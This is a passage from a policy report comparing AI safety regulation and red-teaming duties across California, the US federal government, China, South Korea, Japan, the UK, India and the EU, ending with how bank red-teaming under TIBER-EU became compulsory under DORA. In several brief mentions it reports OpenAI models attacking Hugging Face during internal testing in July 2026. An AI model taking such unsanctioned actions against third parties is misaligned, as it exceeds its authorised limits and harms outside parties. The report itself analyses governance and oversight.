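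Publication also lets outsiders compare frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did shortly before SB 53 took effect. A company that gives no testing period will look weak beside one that promises 20 days. But the median score in their comparison was 18 per cent, which suggests that embarrassment alone does not make companies promise anything precise.

The most direct solution is to let the state decide how good a framework must be. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require the new state office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The aim is to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A standard could, for instance, require a set number of testing days. The bill has not become law, and a poor standard could hold back better methods. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats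 the necessary level of detail as one of the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. Its approach is to trust companies to design their own risk management but enable public bodies to verify their claims.

So far, the developers' frameworks do not show a general shift toward vaguer commitments. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the Risk Reports and outside reviews it added in the same revision are easier to check than many of its earlier promises. OpenAI added its exception for dangerous releases by rivals five months before Newsom signed the law. Google DeepMind raised its security target in 2026.

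Anthropic's change fits the prediction, but the company gave other reasons for it, and OpenAI's change shows that promises were weakening anyway. Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of the law from that of competition.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, shows more clearly what the law adds. It has one version from August 2025 and another from November, after SB 53 had passed. The later version adds a section on reporting risks from internal use, and METR marked which passages come from California and which from the EU. The template now covers more, but it cannot show whether real companies became more or less precise.

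Developers now write separate documents for regulators, which complicates enforcement. The Midas Project based its complaint on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework. A future critic would first have to establish which document is binding. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy could meet that definition whatever its title.

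### False promises under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against misleading safety claims without an AI-specific law because it enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

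This covers companies that SB 53 does not. A start-up that trained a small chatbot and had five million dollars in revenue could face legal action for advertising "independent red teaming before every release" if no independent tester had ever seen the product. The harm also need not be catastrophic.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The inquiry began in the summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the inquiry could bring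 significant costs and change how it designs its models.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation. If the FTC finds one, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to make specific changes, and fines follow if the company breaks the order.

States have similar laws. Florida's attorney general filed a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it alleges that they used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings.

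Consumer law is at the third step of the scale, where breaking a promise is punishable. Like SB 53, it can discourage companies from making specific promises. The effect can be stronger than SB 53's because consumer law does not require anyone to publish a framework, so a company can avoid deception claims about red teaming by saying nothing about it. The FTC could still use the ban on unfair practices against a silent company, but it would have to prove substantial harm, which is much harder than showing that an advertisement was false.

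### From a federal order to voluntary testing

The federal government once imposed a duty on developers that was more specific to red teaming than anything in SB 53. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The duty resembled the fourth step on the scale, a duty to publish, except that only the government would see the results.

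President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A president acting alone can cancel a predecessor's order, but repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature. That difference matters a lot to companies deciding whether to build permanent reporting teams.

Federal testing continued under voluntary agreements, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS reports that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Under these agreements, government experts assess models' abilities and national security implications before release.

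The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought the White House close to a much stricter policy of requiring permission before some models could be released. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which future models with serious security implications would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe". The order that followed in June instead set up a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access.

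The government nonetheless used compulsory powers that month, issuing an export-control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable for non-US citizens. Export controls can stop distribution quickly, but they do not set out in advance which tests a developer should run.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, from the policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table places them on the scale beside the earlier federal measures.

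| Measure | Status | Main effect | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Developers report red-team results to the government | 4, without publication |
| Testing agreements | In use | Government tests with the developer's consent | 1 or 2 |
| June 2026 order | In force | Voluntary early access for the government | 1 or 2 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding safety standards | Between 5 and 6 |
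| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Between 5 and 6 |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before an advanced model's release | 6 |

Requiring government approval and letting the government block a release have different effects when officials are slow. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would keep a model off the market until the government approved it. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the developer release a model unless the government stopped it, so more models would reach the market if the regulator were overworked.

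The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in the Hugging Face hack. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time for developers that release several models a year.

### Whether federal law will override the states

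Congress can replace state AI laws with a national one. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI legislation. That December, the Trump administration issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws it considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

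None of this has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not overridden either act. According to Transformer, none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

OpenAI now supports a national law with mandatory safety standards. It calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become the national standard. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that some of the companies now asking for regulation had pushed less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.

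California's and New York's laws each allow the state to accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own. A developer that followed the federal standard would then satisfy the state's reporting duty, but New York would still require a copy of every report, sent to its office at the same time as to the federal government.

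## China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and India

In the EU and the United States, developers published safety frameworks before legislators required them. In China, legal requirements came first. The country has required a security assessment before the public release of many generative AI services since August 2023, but seventeen of its leading AI companies made joint safety commitments only in December 2024. Japan and the UK have used voluntary measures for years without turning them into binding rules for frontier developers. India briefly told companies to seek permission before release, then settled on voluntary guidelines. South Korea comes closest to the EU's sequence of voluntary frameworks followed by legal requirements.

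### How a Chinese chatbot gets its filing number

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs two filing systems. The older one covers algorithms, starting with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos a user sees, under rules that took effect on 1 March 2022, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The newer one covers the models behind generative AI services and is based on the Interim Measures of August 2023, which seven national authorities issued together. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that these measures are binding but apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to internal research and use.

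The rules require a service to file only if it can influence public opinion or mobilise society, but they define neither criterion. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that, in practice, every public-facing AI service must file, including services developed abroad.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot that runs on its own model. It would go through roughly these steps:

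1. It submits its business licence, the name of the employee responsible for the algorithm, and details of the product, including monthly users and protections for children.
2. It assesses the security of its own algorithm on a CAC template. The CAC has seven templates for different types of algorithm, and the one for generative AI concentrates on national security, misinformation and harmful output.
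3. For the model, it adds its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. The local CAC office discusses the application with the company and tests the model, sometimes over several rounds. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage.
5. If the regulator is satisfied, the company receives a filing number, which it must display with the name of the model.

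The company must then report any change to its filing within ten working days. Another company that builds a travel assistant on the filed model through an API only has to register with the local office, which is quicker.

The CAC receives far more information than it publishes. A public entry in the algorithm register gives the names of the algorithm, the company and the product, the type of algorithm, its main purpose and the filing number, but none of the test results. The CAC releases these entries in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search them all must download and combine the files.

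By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Filings rose by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 added in all of 2025.

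The algorithm register is larger, with 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. It shows who is active in Chinese AI but is a poor guide to how many models exist. DeepSeek had released a series of models but had only two entries, the first of which appeared seven months before the model that made the company famous.

Filing is in effect a request for permission, the strictest step on the scale from promise to permission. Pi and colleagues describe it as pre-market approval. A company that has not filed may be unable to launch and risks removal of its service, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. App stores help enforce the rule by checking compliance before they list a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Shenzhen has also encouraged filing by offering subsidies of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm.

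Public figures do not show how often the CAC punishes a failure to file. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, but that total covers many kinds of violation.

### Two thousand questions and a 90 per cent pass mark

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, describes how to test a generative AI service. It is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing a model.

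The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are types of discrimination. The other three groups are commercial violations (such as disclosing trade secrets), violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

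The company builds three sets of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of the set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
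| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health, with at least 20 questions on each. In a set of 500, a chatbot that refused every question on three subjects would refuse at least 12 per cent, far above the limit. One that refused only the 20 questions on Chinese history would refuse 4 per cent and could still pass.

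The safety test applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't reach 90 per cent by adding a strong filter to an unsafe model, though it must also screen what users type. The Chinese standard is better on this point than Western system cards, which often don't make clear whether a result reflects the model or its safeguards.

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to estimate the overall rate of safe answers. If the true rate is 90 per cent, the margin of error is about two percentage points. But a model can pass overall while failing every question on one subject. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. If it writes only 50 questions on inciting terrorism, a sample of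 1,000 will include about 25 of them. The model could fail all 25 and still pass, because the test allows 100 failures.

The refusal test has the same weakness. A model could answer all 20 questions on one forbidden subject and still refuse 96 per cent of the 500-question set.

The company also writes its own questions. Officials can run their own tests, but Pi and colleagues doubt that authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. CSET's translators are unsure how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

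### Why this is not red teaming for catastrophic risk

The tests for filing a model in China mainly check what the model says, while the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly address what a model enables someone to do or might do by itself. The 31 risks in the Chinese tests do not include help with a biological weapon, skill at hacking or escape from human control. An answer about growing a pathogen might count as endangering national security, but the test would record only one bad answer, not whether the model could guide a biology graduate through the whole process.

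The method also differs from red teaming, since a fixed set of questions is a benchmark. The standard comes closest to red teaming in its section on training, where one suggested measure is to collect questions that can make the particular model produce risky output. Finding those questions takes some adversarial work. The standard also requires monitoring for adversarial attacks once the service is running.

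Filing also differs in timing. It is tied to a public service, so it would not cover models still under internal testing, such as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than any other regime but do not cover agents at all. In early 2026, Chinese regulators used other means to restrict the open-source agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security.

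The Chinese tests serve the government's priorities, which include control of information. They also cover some risks to which American frameworks give little attention, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. But a filing number is almost no evidence that a model is safe in the sense of SB 53 or the EU code.

### What Chinese companies have promised

China's voluntary AI commitments cover some of what filing leaves out. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a pledge that a state-backed industry alliance organised in December 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek were among the first to sign. The companies promised to assess models before release and to test them throughout their life, including by red teaming. A new version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five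 more companies signed.

That same month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for developers. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight. Its "red lines" are unacceptable risks, and crossing one can stop further development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework has the same if-then structure that Western companies use, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

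Companies have published little about how they carry out these promises. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not released the findings.

01.AI and MiniMax, two of the three Chinese companies that had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, helped draft the national testing standard. They had the staff and knowledge to write detailed safety rules, so inability probably does not explain their failure to publish. Ignoring a Seoul promise has very little consequence compared with failing to file, which shuts a company out of the Chinese market.

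Zhang and colleagues want China to require each frontier developer to evaluate catastrophic risk and have a safety framework. They argue that such frameworks fit the first two phases of the country's emergency system, prevention and early warning. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Non-binding guidance from the committee that prepared the testing standard also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

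They also go too far in reading the standard's numerical pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. The pass marks limit how often a model gives forbidden answers, but not what it can do. The standard does show that Chinese regulators can turn guidance into a test quickly. The committee published its first technical document on the subject in February 2024, and the national standard followed fourteen months later.

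### The AI law announced in November 2026

China still has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) points out. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023. On 31 July 2026 the national planning agency promised to speed up the legislation, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

The agency repeated the promise on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its innovation department, announced faster work on a basic, comprehensive law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an enthusiastic account, adds that companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could try out products under supervision. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more closely and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

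Such a disclosure duty could bring Chinese law much closer to requiring companies to disclose red-teaming, especially if "life cycle" includes internal testing. Its effect would depend on who received the information and whether "risks" meant dangerous capabilities or forbidden content. Neither news report gives a date for a draft, and the agency had already promised faster progress three months earlier.

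### South Korea's safety duty and its small fine

In May 2024, South Korea hosted the summit at which companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December. Korean legislators were already working on an AI bill before the summit, and a committee had approved an earlier version in February 2023, so the timing alone doesn't show that the promises led to the law.

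The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations, the same figure as California's. Under the decree, coverage also depends on whether a system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights on a wide scale.

A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It submits the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who can handle these submissions.

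Article 32 does not mention red teaming or adversarial testing. A developer could hardly assess a frontier model's risks without testing it, but the article does not specify a method or create a public record of the results. The Korean duty is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because it requires the risk assessment itself and not only a description of how the company assesses risk. It is weaker than the EU's Article 55, which specifies adversarial testing.

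Enforcement is mild. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), about a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. If a company neglects Article 32, the ministry first has to order it to correct the violation and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so it should not impose any fines before late January 2027. Even the maximum fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, so the main reasons to comply are the ministry's orders and the company's reputation in Korea.

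### Japan: a law without penalties

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that took full effect that September. It mainly aims to promote AI research and use. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no fines and does not require tests. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance or advice. It could also publish its findings, which a Japanese company might fear more than a small fine.

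The government had two main reasons for this approach. Japan was behind other rich countries in using and investing in AI, and ministers did not want new rules to slow it further. They also thought existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and crime, already covered much of the harm. The government planned to add restrictions only where those laws and companies' own efforts were not enough.

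Japan sets out more precise expectations in voluntary documents. In its AI guidelines for business, first published in April 2024, the government asks developers to assess and reduce risks. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red teaming in September 2024 that covers planning the exercise, carrying out attacks and preparing improvements. Japan also led the G7 process that produced the Hiroshima code, and several Japanese companies have answered the OECD's questionnaire about it.

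Japan has passed an AI law but kept its testing rules voluntary, so a count of AI laws would wrongly place it among the countries with binding regulation.

### The United Kingdom: access by agreement

In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government proposed that existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields, with no general AI law at first. It argued that rigid rules could hold back innovation and become outdated quickly. It also wanted to learn more about advanced models before regulating them, and set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) partly for that purpose.

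AISI has no legal right to test a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test their models before release. The institute then arranged access with individual companies. A developer might let it use a model before launch, provide a version with fewer safeguards or share technical information. AISI gives the developer its test findings so that the company can fix weaknesses.

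Developers get free expertise from working with AISI, including national security knowledge that they would struggle to find elsewhere. In return, AISI gets closer access to their models than many regulators with formal powers have. For its July 2026 test, for example, developers let it run their models without cyber classifiers. But a company can refuse access, delay it or offer too little time for testing, and AISI cannot block a release. Access might not continue if AISI's findings threatened an important launch.

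Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative programme, the new government mentioned suitable legislation but named no bill. Ministers had introduced no bill on frontier models by the end of 2025, and they appear not to have introduced one by early December 2026.

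The UK's compulsory register of algorithms, which Pi and colleagues compared with China's, covers only the government's own tools. Public bodies began using it voluntarily in November 2021 and had registered fewer than ten tools by the end of 2022. It became mandatory for central government in February 2024, and by 2025 it held about eighty records. Part of the increase may come from greater use of AI, but the timing suggests that the mandate contributed.

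This is a clear British example of a voluntary practice becoming mandatory, and the resulting system is almost the reverse of China's. The records are public and searchable, and describe how a tool works and what risks it poses. Nobody checks them before publication, and a department that fails to register a tool can still use it.

### India: two weeks of permission

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms in an advisory to obtain explicit government permission before offering undertested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected strongly. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking instead for labels warning users about unreliable output. The original advisory's legal force was doubtful, but for two weeks India's stated policy was stricter than anything the EU or California has adopted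 for general-purpose models.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 took a much lighter approach. They advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on existing legislation. Developers should comply with Indian law, adopt voluntary safety measures, provide a way to complain, and publish transparency reports on the risks their systems pose to people in India. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents. They set no compute threshold and no minimum testing requirement.

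India hosted the next global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Indian and foreign developers made two voluntary commitments. The first is to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. The second is to improve the evaluation of models in different languages and cultural settings. Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities or a promise to hold back a model.

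The second commitment could still improve red teaming, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil, and English-only tests would miss this. The New Delhi commitments also match the priorities of India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), he highlights if-then commitments and capability thresholds but ties AI safety in India to inclusion and institutional readiness. A developer could satisfy the commitments without a safety framework, but it would need more testers who speak Indian languages.

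### The five markets compared

The table covers rules for developers of general-purpose AI, except for the British register.

| Market | Voluntary instrument | Registry or filing | Binding duty to test | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Industry commitments of December 2024 and July 2025 | Filing of algorithms and public generative AI services | Security assessment before public launch, mainly of content | No launch, removal of the service, fines |
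| South Korea | Seoul commitments | Results go to the science ministry, with no public registry | Risk assessment for the most advanced systems, method left open | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order, after the grace period |
| Japan | Business guidelines, red-teaming guide and Hiroshima code | OECD questionnaire, voluntary | None | None |
| United Kingdom | Seoul commitments and access agreements with AISI | Public register of government algorithms | None | None |
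| India | 2025 guidelines and New Delhi commitments | Incident database proposed | None | None for ignoring the guidelines |

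## When a voluntary practice is a precursor to law

Few people would doubt that Britain's voluntary register of government algorithms led to the compulsory one. But in China the legal requirements came first, and the United States went from a duty to report red-team results back to voluntary testing agreements. Voluntary practice did come first in the EU and California, but the order of events doesn't show that it shaped the law.

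### Telling a precursor from a coincidence

Regulators who worry about the same danger may write similar rules without copying anyone. Zhang and colleagues describe governments around the world as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic AI risks. Where that is true, a law's resemblance to a company's policy is not evidence that one came from the other.

A voluntary practice is a precursor if it meets three conditions:

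1. The later rule takes over its text, meaning its wording, structure or figures.
2. The same people or bodies carry it from the voluntary stage to the binding one.
3. The rule would probably have looked different without it.

The third condition is the hardest to check because nobody can know what law legislators would have written without the voluntary practice. The best available evidence is the alternatives they had at the time.

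The safety chapter of the EU code of practice meets all three conditions fairly well. Its frameworks and Model Reports closely resemble the safety frameworks and system cards that companies already published. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) reports that nine experts led the drafting over ten months and held more than ten workshops with model providers. METR, which had compared the companies' frameworks, also took part. The drafters also had an alternative to the companies' practices. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, points out that the code follows a cycle of identifying, analysing, accepting and reducing risks that is common to the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries. A code based only on those industries would probably have had the same cycle but no tiers defined by what a model can do.

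California's SB 53 meets the first condition, since the legislature called safety frameworks an industry best practice and then required them. It probably also meets the third, because Senator Wiener's earlier bill gave legislators a different design to choose from. It is less clear whether SB 53 meets the second, because an independent expert group's report also shaped the law.

The EU AI Act's adversarial testing requirement is a weaker case. A year before the Act entered into force, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models. But the Act shares little with that promise beyond the general idea, and uses a different term for it. New York's disclosure statement, which lists a developer's addresses and owners, has no obvious voluntary precursor.

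### An argument in four premises

People who expect voluntary AI safety practices to lead to good law rely, often without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. Voluntary practice gives lawmakers workable rules.
2. Firms that already follow those rules resist them less and want their rivals bound.
3. The law takes over the substance of the practice as well as its vocabulary.
4. Binding firms to the practice improves their conduct.

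Therefore voluntary practice helps bring about worthwhile binding rules. The first two premises concern whether a law passes and the other two concern whether it does any good, so someone could accept the first two and still think the law useless.

Lawmakers find it easier to require something that several companies have already done, because they can see what it costs and nobody can credibly claim it is impossible. But a working voluntary scheme also gives a government a reason to wait. Britain, for example, has had access agreements with developers since 2023 and still appears to have no bill on frontier models.

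A delay in legislating can be deliberate, though, and temporary. The European Supervisory Authorities (2019), the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, advised the Commission in April 2019 on red-team tests of financial firms. They considered a specific framework premature because firms' cyber defences differed so much, and they recommended starting with a voluntary scheme. But they also asked for an explicit legal basis and envisaged tests coordinated by public authorities in the long term. EU legislators adopted a compulsory scheme less than four years later. British ministers have set out no comparable next step for their agreements with developers. Prior practice therefore makes a law easier to write but doesn't create the political will to pass it.

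The second premise depends on what a law costs a firm that already complies. Suppose developer A spends 40 million dollars a year on red teaming and its rival B spends nothing. A law that mandates this spending would require no extra testing from A and would remove B's cost advantage. But A would also have to pay for lawyers and record-keeping, say 10 million dollars a year, and could no longer cut its testing budget in a bad year. A will support the law only if slowing B down is worth more than the added expense and lost flexibility. If B is too small to matter, or is beyond the law's reach, A may well lobby against the law even though it already does the required testing.

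Both kinds of behaviour occur in AI. OpenAI had a safety framework when it opposed California's earlier bill, and Meta has published a framework but refuses to sign the EU code. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make the act stricter. It did so after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, when it was already tightening its monitoring and had the most to gain from rivals doing the same. The premise holds for some firms some of the time, which may be enough to pass a law if the timing is right.

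### How much of the EU code companies had already written

If developers write the rules that a law later adopts, the law may simply require whatever they found convenient. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on this objection to the third premise. For each safety measure in the code's third draft, researchers on the study, which comes from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, collected relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. These documents included safety frameworks, system cards, research papers and vulnerability-reporting policies.

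For most measures, the researchers found relevant quotations from at least five companies. They separately listed the measures, commitments and sub-sections for which they found fewer than three. They did not treat a quotation as proof that a company complied with the measure.

Counting quotations is a good way to find out whether the drafters invented a topic, but a poor measure of how much of the substance came from companies. If a measure requires independent evaluators to test every model, a company's statement that it "may work with external experts where appropriate" is relevant but hardly a precedent. SaferAI's low scores for company frameworks suggest that many of the quoted passages were similarly weak. A measure with five quotations could therefore still require far more than any of the five companies had promised.

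Campos, who is also one of the mapping's co-authors, compared the final code with company practice in August 2025. The table gives his assessment.

| Subject | Company practice | What he expected the code to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Among the most advanced areas, but system cards sometimes appeared well after the model | Companies finish their evaluations before release |
| Stopping at unacceptable risk | Usual in frameworks, with exceptions | Temporary safeguards no longer replace a stop |
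| Range of risks | Each company picked its own | Everyone covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Risk scenarios | Almost none published, except by Meta | Companies base tests and thresholds on written scenarios |
| Estimates of risk | Some probably made internally, none published | Companies give the regulator at least a rough range |
| Thresholds | No company set measurable limits in advance for every risk | Measurable limits become normal |
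| Protection against theft | Anthropic had just excluded many insiders from its standard | Protection covers all attackers other than states, including insiders |

The first two rows had ample precedent. Campos describes the rules on acceptable risk as mostly generalising what companies already did. Written scenarios, risk estimates and protection against insiders had much less precedent, and they are among the most useful items for an outsider who wants to dispute a company's judgement. Without a scenario, for example, a critic can't tell what a threshold for biological weapons is supposed to prevent.

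The row on theft is the clearest evidence that lawmakers did not copy only what was convenient. Anthropic narrowed its standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and Campos suspects that defending against insiders had proved harder than the company expected. The final code, published two months later, still covered insiders. Campos is not neutral, since he regards the code as an improved version of SaferAI's own earlier work, but anyone can compare the code with Anthropic's standard on this point.

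The objection is stronger where the code lets companies choose their own risk tiers. In those provisions, the drafters kept the freedom companies had under their own frameworks, along with the substance of those frameworks.

Campos guessed that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. Outsiders cannot check whether they did, because Model Reports are confidential. Evidence on whether binding rules improve conduct therefore has to come from older cases.

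### How the EU made red teaming compulsory for banks

The closest precedent is in European finance. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework for red-team tests of financial institutions. Many of these institutions must now undergo such tests under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law to protect the financial sector from computer failures and cyberattacks.

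A small control team inside the bank manages the test, while the staff who defend the bank's systems don't know it is happening. An outside company spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. The red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called flags. If the attackers get stuck, the control team may help them, for example by giving them access to an internal network, so they can test the later stages. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders replay the attack together and try out alternatives, which is known as purple teaming.

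Twelve weeks of attacking is about 60 business days, while the EU code for AI suggests at least 20 for most tests, including preparation and analysis.

The TIBER-EU framework spread before it became law. By September 2024, sixteen countries had adopted it and institutions had completed more than 100 tests, according to the ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024). DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, and its detailed testing rules followed that June.

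| | Voluntary TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Institutions choose to take part | Authorities identify those that must |
| Frequency | No legal interval | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Target | Live systems behind critical functions | The same |
| Roles | Control team, defenders, intelligence provider, red team and the authority's cyber team | The same |
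| Purple teaming | A shared best practice, with an ECB guide from 2022 | Compulsory |
| Legal result | Other authorities recognise the test | The authority also attests that the institution met its duty |

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), these institutions normally have to run tests:

- banks that regulators class as systemically important, worldwide or nationally
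- payment institutions that handled over 150 billion euros of payments in each of the previous two years
- electronic money institutions above the same limit, or with over 40 billion euros of electronic money outstanding
- central securities depositories, which hold securities, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers
- the largest trading venues and insurers.

An authority can exempt an institution if a test isn't justified, and it can add other institutions. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and references from five earlier assignments. An institution may use its own staff as testers, but it has to hire external ones for at least every third test.

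TIBER-EU easily passes the first part of the precursor test. DORA requires its detailed rules to be "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework". The Commission stated in the first recital of those rules that they mirror TIBER-EU's method, process and structure, and it justified the 12-week minimum by experience with earlier tests. The ECB considers the core requirements of TIBER-EU and the DORA rules identical.

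The same bodies also worked on the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. The European Supervisory Authorities drafted the detailed rules in agreement with the ECB, and several national authorities planned to keep using the cyber teams that had overseen the voluntary tests. The ECB now supervises compulsory tests of the eurozone's largest banks, based on the framework it wrote.

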